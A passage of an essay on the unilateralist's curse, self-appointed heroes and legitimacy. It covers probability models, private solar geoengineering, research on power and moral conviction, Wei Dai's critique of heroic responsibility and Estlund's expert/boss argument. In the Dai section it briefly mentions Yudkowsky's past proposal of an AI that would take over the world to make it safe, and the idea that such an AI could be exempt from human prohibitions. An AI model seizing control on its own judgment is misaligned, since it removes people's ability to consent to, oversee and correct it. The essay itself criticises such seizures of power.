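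They leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the voters may lean towards action, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Such a vote also leaves out the people who would have to live with the result. A poll of gene-drive laboratories would not include villagers from the region where the biologist wants to release her mosquitoes.

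### Whether rational people already correct for it

The curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without considering what the others' inaction means. A sufficiently rational altruist would consider this, but Bostrom and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest, in their discussion of thresholds, that rational altruists are therefore immune.

Suppose fifteen researchers could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a beneficial one, and each researcher independently has a 75% chance of judging the paper correctly. If they all act on their own judgement and the paper is harmful, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will publish it. One researcher who thinks the paper is beneficial reasons that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which would mean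 that they all thought it was harmful. In that case the chance that the paper is beneficial is less than one in a million, so she stays silent too.

But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from their silence, and her own impression is again her best guide. So she should publish, and the same reasoning begins again. If the researchers all follow the same strategy, the only stable one is to publish at random some of the time. With these numbers, a researcher with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed the same problem in 1998 for juries that must reach unanimous verdicts.

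As a result, a harmful paper is published 43% of the time and a beneficial one goes unpublished 18% of the time. This is much better than near-certain publication, and adding more researchers barely changes it. But the group is now wrong in about 30% of cases, whereas one member deciding alone would be wrong in 25%, and a majority vote in less than 2%. So even perfectly rational people should look for a way to decide together, or at least agree on who decides.

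Some evidence suggests that real people make this sort of correction. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues found in 2003 that firms bidding in American federal auctions were good at allowing for the winner's curse. But firms that bid often can learn from their mistakes, and they have a strong reason to, because those mistakes lose them money. A biologist who releases a gene drive does it once, and if she is wrong, other people suffer most of the harm.

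### Existing pressures to conform

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then also at Oxford, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already deal with the problem. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so perhaps she is simply the most optimistic. Armstrong thinks she should pass the drug on anyway, because the later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too hopeful about their own ideas, but society gains when many try and the market rejects the failures.

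Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such filter exists. He names three areas: small risks of enormous harm, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies that they haven't yet learned to regulate. His example of the first is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. Safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments may not suit this research, and there is so little data on accidents that experts' estimates vary widely. In the model, wider errors have the same effect as moving up the first table.

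*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and rejects any general principle of conformity. It argues that people are already held back by loyalty to friends and factions, by the risk of prison, lawsuits, or lost funding or promotion if they dissent, and by the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It also cites the reflex to agree with a group, which Solomon Asch demonstrated in experiments where people endorsed plainly wrong answers. The essay concludes that another source of caution would slow progress in most fields, and that people who oppose a particular action should argue from its specific harms.

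The model can accommodate most of this list. A scientist who expects to lose her job if she acts alone will do it only if she thinks the benefit is large, so the threat works like a threshold above zero. Four people whose fear of punishment already gives them a threshold of 1 need no further correction. If they read Bostrom and colleagues and raise it to 2, they will start an initiative worth +1 only half the time. Properly applied, the principle of conformity requires no extra caution where existing pressures are strong enough, so a critic who shows that they are is applying the principle rather than refuting it. The difficulty of finding better ways to do things is different, because it reduces the number of people who can act but doesn't make those people more careful.

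The pressures vary a good deal in strength. A civil servant who leaks a document may go to prison, and a doctor who challenges her profession may lose her career. The biologist who releases her mosquitoes at night may reasonably expect not to be found out. A scientist who publishes a dangerous result may even win a prize for originality. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that deference to the Church held scholars back in earlier centuries, and that the curse may therefore be a greater risk in science now than it ever was.

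Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them, and a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the 2013 version of their paper also mentioned Galileo, whom the principle might have required to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version dropped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, perhaps because they were rarer but more spectacular than the failures. They add that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far. If other forces made past societies far too timid, a tendency towards too much action would have brought them closer to the right amount.

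That reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical evidence. Its defenders can attribute a mostly harmful record of lone action to the curse, and a mostly good one to a society that was too timid. Someone who invokes the curse against a particular plan therefore has to show that few pressures restrain the people who could carry it out.

### Blocking a good initiative

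The same arithmetic applies when any one person can stop something. If an initiative worth +1 needs the consent of five people, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. Giving more people a veto makes the outcome worse, just as adding people who could act alone does in the original case.

Bostrom and colleagues use the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They acknowledge that many vetoes reflect national interests, but governments usually defend their vetoes as serving the common good, and some are probably sincere. The principle of conformity therefore applies to those who can block an initiative as well as to those who can start one. A permanent member that alone opposes a resolution should ask what the other four have seen that it hasn't.

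For someone who holds a veto, the curse is a reason to let things happen, though people often cite it as a reason to hold back. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore not a solution. Such a rule would stop the biologist, but it would probably also stop a gene drive that nearly every health ministry in the region wanted. Majority voting avoids both problems, at least among people with similar aims.

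### Shared goals and independent errors

The model assumes that everyone is trying to promote the same common good. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objected that this was false of Galileo and the Church, and of Ellsberg and the officials whose conduct the Pentagon Papers exposed. The assumption also fails for two of the essay's own examples, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The Nazis and slaveholders who opposed them did not share their goals. The model doesn't apply to such cases, so they don't show that it is wrong, and nobody should have used it to tell Schindler or Tubman to defer. A more telling example from the essay is Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors in Vienna in the 1840s to wash their hands before delivering babies. He and the colleagues who rejected his advice all wanted fewer mothers to die.

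The problem can remain when people's goals differ. Suppose five people would each make a private profit worth 0.5 from an initiative whose value to everyone else is −1. Each now acts if her estimate of that value plus her profit is above zero, as if the initiative looked half as harmful. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. Sharing information would help less, because it could correct their errors but wouldn't remove the profit.

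The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Experts read the same journals and train under the same professors, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five make identical errors, the chance of a mistaken launch falls back to 16%, the same as for one person. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the chance is about 41% for five people and 54% for ten, compared with 58% and 82% when errors are independent. So the simple formula probably overstates the danger in most real professions.

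Shared errors weaken the remedies too. With the same correlation, averaging five estimates leaves a 10% chance of going ahead wrongly, compared with 1% for independent errors, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Another commenter on the essay imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Anyone who disagrees with him seems to be defying a huge majority, although that majority is only repeating one person's opinion. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", since a group is worth deferring to only if its members have thought for themselves. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and I think it's the most useful version for someone deciding whether to defer.

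### Private solar geoengineering

In 2016 the paper's example of countries cooling the planet was hypothetical. The technique, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Armstrong thought most cities could afford it, but that none was likely to start a major project against the rest of the world's wishes, because governments now settle such matters through international agreements.

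Two entrepreneurs, Luke Iseman and Andrew Song, were the first to test this. They founded the American company Make Sunsets in 2022. That April, according to Mexico News Daily, Iseman burned sulphur in the Mexican state of Baja California Sur and put the gas into weather balloons he had bought on Amazon, hoping they would burst high up. Nobody monitored or recovered the balloons, so the company doesn't know what happened to them. It sells customers "cooling credits" to pay for further launches.

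In January 2023, Mexico's national science council, Conacyt, responded with *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), which announced that the country would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. The council complained that Make Sunsets had acted without notice and without the consent of the government or nearby communities. The company stopped its launches in Mexico, according to de la Garza's *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (2023), but continued launching balloons elsewhere.

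The American regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, was slower. It acknowledged in a press release (EPA 2025) that it had known of Make Sunsets since 2023 and had not investigated. In April 2025 it gave the company 30 days to answer questions about its launches, of which there had been more than 124. SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* collected reactions. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law, said that the Clean Air Act, which the agency had relied on, didn't squarely apply. Iseman replied that he would not be deterred because "we've got a planet to cool!" He said his largest balloon had carried 3.1 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, less than a cross-country flight emits.

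Iseman was right about the quantities. EPA's *Government Action* puts the company's total releases at about 0.1 tons by May 2025, and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni told SRM360 that some American coal plants emit over 20 tons of sulphate a day. Nobody has shown that the balloons did harm or measurably cooled anything. Armstrong's prediction still stands, since this is not a major project. But his confidence in institutions seems less justified, because the EPA took two years to ask its first questions and then had to review whether it had the power to stop the launches. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, later said that a larger release would be a clearer violation, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. That may deter a company that publicises its launches and hopes to expand, but if someone starts on a larger scale, much will depend on how quickly the regulator acts.

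The company's move also illustrates a weakness that Bostrom and colleagues saw in deferring to national law. If each country decides for itself whether to allow something that affects the whole world, the most permissive country decides for all of them. Mexico could stop launches from its own territory but not from the United States. Florida and Tennessee have since banned geoengineering, but their bans don't apply in other states.

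Make Sunsets was still operating in December 2026. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no federal order to close it and reported, from the company's own unaudited accounts, that it had $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months. The company made its first monthly profit, $6,813, in October, but its revenue fell by about two-thirds in November. Its founders may well believe in their work, since they could make that much money more easily in other ways. But a company that earns more when it launches more has a reason to judge launches favourably, which is the effect private profit has in the model.

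Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has far more money. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles, which it wants to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Co-founder Yanai Yedvab told Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments may need the technology in a decade and find it unfinished. That is a serious argument, and if Stardust waits for a government to buy its particles, it won't be deciding on its own to cool the planet.

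It may nevertheless increase the number of governments that can. If a launch would be mildly harmful, with V* = −1, the chance that some government wrongly goes ahead is 29% when two are able to and 97% when twenty are. Those figures assume that the governments all want what is best for the world, but Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering to gain a strategic advantage. A treaty could prevent any of them from acting alone, but if it required every government to agree, a single mistaken or self-interested refusal could block a launch the world needed. Public opposition has already stopped much smaller projects. Marcus describes a 2024 test in Alameda, California, which sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier until residents objected that nobody had consulted them.

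## Why good intentions do not make values reliable

The unilateralist's curse arises even when people's errors are random. A wish for money, status or power makes matters worse because it biases a person's judgment toward what suits her, and she may not notice.

A would-be hero may have a sincere wish to help, sound judgment about what would help, and reliable values, but she can have any one of these without the others. Reliable values are ones that keep guiding her choices well under power, pressure, flattery and the passage of time. People often take her sincerity as proof that she has both sound judgment and reliable values.

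In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre asked the French National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. Few people doubted his sincerity, and his admirers called him the Incorruptible. By June 1794 he was the most prominent member of a wartime government. He backed a law that denied lawyers to defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal, and he saw conspirators nearly everywhere, including among old allies. He probably still wanted a virtuous republic, but he had lost his judgement and abandoned his earlier principles.

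Executives at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had sound judgement without the wish to help. Their chief lawyer correctly wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but the company kept selling it, and the industry publicly denied that it was addictive for another three decades. A person can also have reliable values without the wish to help or sound judgement. A hypothetical example is a village treasurer who has refused every bribe for thirty years but has never wanted to improve the world, and who is so easily fooled that she puts the village's savings into a salesman's worthless scheme.

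Reliability is the hardest of the three for a person to check in herself. She can ask herself whether she means well, and she can compare her past predictions with what happened. But if she has never held much power, she has no record of how she behaves with it.

### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave a reason to expect sincere people to err toward taking power. Revolutionaries have often believed themselves morally better than the corrupt rulers they overthrew, and then become corrupt themselves. Yudkowsky suggests that this tendency evolved. Ancestors who honestly thought the tribe needed them in charge gained power, used it for their own benefit without having planned to, and left more descendants. Those descendants may therefore sincerely want to take over for everyone's good, and be just as sincere when everyone would be better off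 without them in charge.

Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If human minds tend to produce the conviction "I must take power for everyone's good" whether or not it is true, then having the conviction is weak evidence for it. To the person who has it, the conviction feels like a plain fact about the world rather than a bias. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) quotes Andy Fastow, the finance chief whose schemes hid the debts of the energy company Enron until it collapsed in 2001. Fastow recalled that he had been "kind of a hero" there and had thought he was doing a good thing. He had made tens of millions of dollars from the schemes, and he had strong reasons to describe himself this way afterwards. But if he was telling the truth, he did not feel that he was doing it for the money.

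Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that 5% of the situations in which someone might seize control truly call for it. Suppose also that the conviction arises in 90% of those situations and in 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 situations, 50 call for it, and the conviction arises in 45 of them. It also arises in 190 of the remaining 950. So 235 people are convinced and 45 of them are right:

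P(right | convinced) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

The conviction raises the probability from 5% to 19%, but four in five of the people who feel it are still wrong. In the table, the 90% stays fixed and the other two numbers vary.

| Situations that truly call for it | Conviction arises wrongly in 20% of the rest | In 5% | In 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
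| 5% | 19% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% | 96% |

Getting better at recognising real emergencies hardly helps. Even if the conviction arose in every situation that called for it, rather than in 90% of them, it would be right only 21% of the time. Its reliability depends mostly on how often it arises when it shouldn't, and a person can't learn that by examining how strongly she feels.

Yudkowsky proposes a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. This sounds absurd, but he words it this way because if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is. If everyone in the example obeys the rule, it prevents 45 justified seizures of power and 190 unjustified ones. Yudkowsky still judges by consequences, but he judges ways of deciding rather than individual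 decisions. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the philosopher R. M. Hare had made a similar argument. Hare thought that a being with perfect knowledge and no bias could work out the best act each time, but that ordinary people usually do better by following good general rules.

A hero might accept that she has only a 19% chance of being right and act anyway, because so much is at stake. Acting has a positive expected value if the benefit of being right is more than 4.2 times the harm of being wrong. The arithmetic is sound, but she must estimate the benefit and the harm using the same judgment that led to her conviction, and someone who wants to take control will find it easy to believe that disaster will follow if she doesn't.

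The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because any cause that makes the conviction common among people who are wrong has the same effect. The story does affect which rules the argument supports. It explains why people should distrust a plan that would give them power or money. It is less clear why they should distrust a conclusion that brings them nothing, as in the philosophers' example of pushing a stranger in front of a train to save five others. Yudkowsky considers the reply that no human could be certain enough of the facts in that example, but he thinks it dodges the question, because real life can force such choices on people. He keeps the ordinary prohibitions as a principle for humans, but says he wouldn't impose them on a well-designed AI, which would have no inherited tendency to be corrupted by power. A commenter objected that the humans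 designing such an AI would themselves be corrupted.

### What moral conviction does

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people regard as matters of fundamental right and wrong. Researchers measure moral conviction by asking, for instance, how far a person's view on abortion is connected to her core moral beliefs. Across 21 issues in three studies, people who held a view with more moral conviction were also more likely to regard it as objectively true, with a correlation of 0.50. They also feel they have less choice about acting on it. This resembles the conviction Yudkowsky describes, which seems like both a fact and an obligation, although the studies don't show whether people's convictions were mistaken.

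Conviction also affects how people judge the means. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, had participants read about a murder defendant who was guilty, innocent, or of uncertain guilt. He was then either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. Participants who knew he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those who knew he was innocent thought it equally unfair. Only participants who were unsure of his guilt judged his death differently depending on whether he had been tried.

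This is less alarming than it first appears, because a person can think that a murderer got what he deserved and still condemn whoever lynched him. In another experiment, some participants had a say in which charity would receive a donation and others did not. Participants recognised that having a say was fairer, but those with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the result only by whether the charity shared their position. So people with strong convictions can still notice an unfair procedure, but their convictions stop them from holding it against a result they like. That is still a serious problem in someone who is about to choose the procedure herself.

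The evidence on authority is better. After the US Supreme Court upheld Oregon's law on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral convictions about assisted suicide were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. Hanson and colleagues replicated this in 2016 with the ruling on same-sex marriage. There is also limited evidence about behaviour from one experiment. Mullen and Nadler (2008) had participants read about a trial, then gave them a pen to fill in a questionnaire. Participants were more likely to steal the pen if the verdict had gone against their moral convictions. Because the experiment measured only petty theft, it is weak evidence about acts as serious as coups.

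Skitka and colleagues conclude that people tolerate nearly any means, including lying and violence, to achieve a morally preferred end. The experiments don't fully support this, because participants mostly judged what other people had done, and much of the research comes from Skitka's own group. But the general pattern is well supported. People with strong moral convictions are also harder for a majority to sway, and they vote, protest and volunteer more. In a study of the refugee crisis in Hungary, they were more likely to work in camps and collect donations. A reformer needs this independence when everyone around her is wrong, but it also makes her much harder to correct when she is the one who is wrong.

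### What power does

Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. Experiments suggest that whether it does depends on the person, though the results differ on how much. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as fairness and compassion are to a person's self-image, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). In their survey of 173 working adults, feeling powerful went with more reported selfish behaviour at work among people with a weak moral identity, and with less among people with a strong one.

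The researchers then asked 102 students to write about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Those who had written about power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong. Would-be heroes almost certainly think of themselves as moral, so they will find this result encouraging.

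She shouldn't rely on it. The sample was small for showing that one trait reverses the effect of another, and writing about power for a few minutes is very different from having it. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues failed to replicate another well-known result that used this writing exercise. Culture may matter as well. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish.

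Experiments that give people power over money are less reassuring. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options. Participants who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but over time power worsened their behavior too. In a similar experiment, Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way.

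Power may also make people surer of their moral judgements. *Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* argues that managers who feel powerful see less ambiguity about what is right and wrong, and therefore punish people more severely. If so, a hero whose success gives her power will feel more certain that she is right, even if she has learned nothing new about the problem.

### People who punish without being asked

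In a 2022 study, Fan Xuan Chen and colleagues used a questionnaire they had written to measure how far people see themselves as someone who watches for wrongdoing and punishes it without the authority to do so. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, people who scored highly tended to be extraverted, to enjoy complex thinking and to regard themselves as kind and moral. They wanted others to notice and appreciate how right they were. They also had few qualms about ignoring due process or punishing innocent people to deter future wrongdoers. Chen found no link with gender or political identity.

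These correlations come from questionnaires, so they show how such people describe themselves, not what they do. They do show that people can think themselves kind and still accept harm to the innocent, so a hero who relies on her own sense of her motives will be reassured too easily. In UBC News' *Vigilantes seeking justice can also spell trouble for workplaces, study finds* (2022), the researchers acknowledged that vigilantes can correct the failures of authorities who let wrongdoers off. But a vigilante with incomplete information may ruin a business's reputation or drive someone out of a job without a hearing.

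In *Evil* (1997), the American social psychologist Roy Baumeister named four main roots of cruelty: the wish for gain, wounded pride, idealism and, more rarely, pleasure in hurting people. A robber usually has no reason to keep hurting his victim once he has the money, but an idealist may think that her victims are enemies of everything good and that mercy would be a failure of duty. Baumeister thought this was why people who believed they were building a better society committed some of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century.

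Baumeister began with cruelty and looked for its causes, so his cases can't show how often idealists become cruel. Very few idealists ever kill anyone. His cases do show, though, that idealism isn't a safeguard against cruelty. Someone who feels cruel impulses may be ashamed of them and hold back, but if she believes that cruelty is her duty, she will feel guilty if she doesn't act.

### Wei Dai's reassessment

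In a late 2025 LessWrong comment, Wei Dai reassessed heroic responsibility "in light of subsequent events". He took up another user's point that if many people adopt the attitude in service of their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. For example, if 95 out of 100 heroes each do one unit of good and the other five each do 20 units of harm, the total is negative. Dai added that people with biased beliefs may do just as much harm, even if they want what everyone else wants. He thought the attitude had contributed to the race between AI companies whose leaders say they are saving the world. He wrote that heroic responsibility might make sense if people could easily overcome their biases, but since they can't, it is irresponsible to spread the idea.

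One defender answered that most powerful people wanted influence and were not taking heroic responsibility for the world. Dai asked how anyone could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference mattered if most people are corrupted whatever their original intentions. The defender replied that someone motivated by responsibility stays with a problem after most others would give up, turns down money and prestige that don't interest her, and still resembles her earlier self years later. The defender said that someone who mainly wants power switches causes for better rewards and works with whoever can advance her.

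These signs are useful, but they mostly appear after a person has held power for some time, when it may be too late to take that power away. Investors and voters have much less evidence when they first choose whom to trust. People who want power also have a reason to fake the signs that are easy to fake.

The same defender had said that people who take responsibility for some part of the world don't usually put themselves at the centre of visible power. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had once proposed building an AI that would take over the world to make it safe. If supporters thought that even Yudkowsky, who came up with this idea of responsibility, had misapplied it, Dai wrote, they needed to find out what went wrong and how others could avoid the same mistake. The defender answered that, at the time, building such an AI didn't look like a route to wealth or prestige.

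The defender also denied that power corrupts most people, and named Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as people who had enormous influence and were not corrupted. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bacon was a poor example, because in 1621 Parliament impeached him, as Lord Chancellor, for taking money from people with cases before him, and he confessed. But the defender was probably thinking of Bacon's writings on scientific method, and he was offered the bribes because he held a high office with wide discretion, not because of those writings.

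That fits another of the defender's suggestions, that narrow powers corrupt less than broad ones. A billionaire can do almost anything with her money, so many people have a reason to flatter and manipulate her. An engineer in charge of a missile-warning system controls only a few things, so few people would gain by corrupting him. Someone who wants to fix one problem also has little use for power over everything else. In experiments by Bendahan and by Giurge, leaders with a wider choice of payouts behaved more selfishly. This offers the suggestion some support, although the effect may be partly because a wider choice gave them more opportunity to be selfish. I find limiting power the most useful idea in the exchange, because a hero can do it without knowing how corruptible she is. She can seek only the powers her task requires and arrange to lose them when it ends.

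Another participant proposed restricting heroic responsibility to exclude actions that some notable group would regard as very harmful overall. Dai replied that nobody had tested this restriction, whereas societies already use informed consent, company boards, courts and the separation of powers to limit the damage done by bad values and biased beliefs. He argued that heroic responsibility weakens these protections if it implies that a hero may ignore a judge or a board to get the job done, and that people who praise a hero for doing so can't consistently criticise others who do the same. His example was Sam Altman's fight to remain chief executive of OpenAI when its board dismissed him in 2023. Another defender answered that any founder may fight a dismissal by honest and lawful means, and that Yudkowsky's version of the idea rules out dishonest or unlawful means.

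The participant who had proposed the restriction also doubted that boards and courts make much difference in the cases that worried Dai. That may be true of the boards he had in mind, but it is less convincing as a general claim, because an outside check can help even when the reviewers are mediocre. In the earlier example, 45 convinced people are right and 190 are wrong. Suppose each must persuade an independent reviewer who approves 80% of the justified plans and 20% of the others. Then 36 justified plans and 38 unjustified ones go ahead, so 49% of the plans that go ahead are justified, up from 19% without review. If two such reviewers must both approve, the figure is 79%. The improvement disappears if the hero chooses reviewers who share her biases, so it matters that someone else chooses them.

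### Whether the attitude is neutral

Someone else in the discussion objected that bad people won't heed Dai's warning, so good people gain nothing by heeding it. Rational thinking can also serve bad ends, and nobody advises good people to give it up. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* reaches a similar view by comparing Martin Luther King with Osama bin Laden. King could have decided that he was only one minister in one church, and bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job, but both took responsibility. Campaigners who want more houses in a town do the same, as do neighbours who will do whatever it takes to block them. The essay advises readers to consider whether a goal is right before they cheer anyone on.

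One reader replied that trying hard to do right is a sign of moral strength, whatever the person's other failings. This oddly implies that bin Laden earns some credit for his persistence. The reader partly avoids this implication by adding that people are also to blame if they aren't careful about whether they are right. But then people earn most of the moral credit for being careful, and a careless, determined person is worse than a careless, lazy one because she will do more harm.

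Even if the attitude is neutral, spreading it may not have neutral effects. If destroying is easier than helping, giving everyone more determination will help the destroyers more. Where helping is as easy as destroying, as it is for most people who start charities or campaign for new houses, more determination should do good on balance, since most people aren't trying to harm anyone. Dai's case is therefore strongest for the few activities in which one person can do enormous damage alone. It also depends on whether the idea changes what destructive people do. Bin Laden acted without ever having heard of heroic responsibility, but the idea might lead someone with mild delusions and a vague sense of mission to act.

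### Distrusting the decision to do nothing

One user teased Dai that his next step would be to decide it was up to him to stop all these would-be heroes from ruining everything. More seriously, if people should distrust their reasoning when it leads them to act, perhaps they should distrust it equally when it leads them not to.

People should sometimes distrust their reasons for doing nothing, too. Inaction is usually easier and safer, and it spares a person the embarrassment of being wrong in public. The thought "it isn't my place to interfere" may therefore be as self-serving as "only I can save them". In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures with the opposite bias to ours, who exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. Without a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's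 oxygen. Humans don't generally have this bias, but an anxious person can have it about a particular decision, and distrusting herself more would only make it worse.

In *Wei Dai’s Shortform*, Dai worries about the opposite danger, that people who set out to solve the problems of advanced AI will become overconfident in their own solutions because their livelihoods and social status come to depend on having one. A reply warns against endless scepticism, since every useful idea is half-formed at first and someone who demands secure foundations from the start will never get anywhere. Both are right, and they are mostly talking about different activities. A half-formed idea does little harm while people are still discussing it and can drop it if it turns out to be wrong, but it is much more dangerous once someone has the power to impose it.

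So self-distrust counts most against conclusions that would benefit the person who reaches them, and against acts that nobody could correct afterwards. The biologist who doubts her own motives has a good reason not to release her mosquitoes, but hardly any reason not to publish her data, petition the health ministry or tell the newspapers that children are dying. If she decides to do none of these either, she should be suspicious of that decision, because she loses nothing by it and children may be harmed.

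Sometimes waiting is as irreversible as acting, and there is nobody to consult. Petrov had only minutes to decide whether to report an attack. A person in that position has to rely on her own judgment, even if it is flawed. The best she can do may be to notice which choice would suit her better and demand more evidence for that one.

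## What gives one person the authority to act for everyone

Petrov had to rely on his own judgement, but the Soviet military had given him the job of judging such warnings. Nobody has asked the biologist to release mosquitoes. Suppose that her values are reliable, that she isn't merely the most optimistic of twenty researchers, and that her mosquitoes would end malaria in the region without side effects. A villager can still complain that nobody asked him, and her being right about the mosquitoes doesn't answer that complaint.

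A critic who asks what gives a self-appointed hero the authority to act for everyone is questioning her legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind or gravely affect others. Having that right is different from being correct about what to do. She can't gain it just by becoming wiser or kinder, so the objection applies even to an ideal hero.

### From expert to boss

The American philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. His reply to such people is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He denies that their knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require or forbid what others do.

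Estlund argues that even doctors, whom patients defer to because they know more, get their right to treat someone mainly from that person's consent. If a man refuses an operation, a surgeon may not drug him and perform it, even if the surgeon is right that he needs it. Doing good doesn't create a right to command either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) cites the philosopher A. John Simmons's example of Amnesty International, which would use people's money to protect human rights but can't require dues from anyone who never joined.

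Simmons also imagines a state that annexes part of a neighbouring country and then governs it justly. Most people feel that the state had no right to take the territory, even if the inhabitants are better off. His opponents suspect that this feeling comes from knowing that real annexations usually bring injustice and violence. The villager's complaint may likewise be persuasive only because people who release things at night are so often wrong.

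Estlund's argument doesn't depend on such feelings. Suppose one religion is true. If knowing the truth conferred authority, its followers could rule everybody else, including people who honestly can't see that it is true. Few people would accept this from any religion but their own. Estlund concludes that a justification for power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious, such as a Nazi's objection to racial equality, but not views that are merely mistaken. A villager who fears the mosquitoes may be mistaken, but he is neither crazy nor vicious, so his objection counts.

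In a debate at Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund said some bosses have a good answer to his question, so it wasn't rhetorical. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. That worry is reasonable, because the test's result depends heavily on who decides which points of view are qualified.

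But Estlund doesn't think that numbers confer authority either. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, he argues, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance of affecting the result. People also want a procedure that is better than chance at finding good answers. His model is the jury trial. When a jury acquits a man, his neighbours may not punish him themselves, even if they know that he did it. The verdict binds them partly because trials are fairly good at establishing guilt, but it doesn't stop binding them just because the jury was wrong. Otherwise, anyone who felt sure of the truth could ignore it.

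Estlund uses the vigilante as an example of someone who may be right and still lack the authority to act. The comparison also limits the objection, because he thinks private punishment would be permissible for some wrongs if there were no adequate public system of justice. The biologist, however, does have a health ministry, even if it is slow. The objection is far weaker where the authorities are themselves committing the crimes, as they were around Oskar Schindler.

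Estlund's idea of normative consent might give a determined hero a better argument. Suppose a neighbour has helped me a lot lately and now asks me to work under her direction while she clears out her garage. If it would be wrong of me to refuse, Estlund thinks I am under her authority even if I do refuse, because I can't escape a duty by wrongly declining it. The biologist could say that the villagers would be wrong to refuse an end to malaria, and that their refusal therefore doesn't count.

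Estlund's account rules out this argument. Normative consent can put me under a duty to obey my neighbour, but it doesn't permit her to force me. It also doesn't apply to my body or property. If I wrongly refuse to lend her my car, she still may not take it. Releasing the mosquitoes is more like taking the car than giving an order. In one respect it is worse than giving an order, because the villagers could disobey an order.

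### Authority as a service

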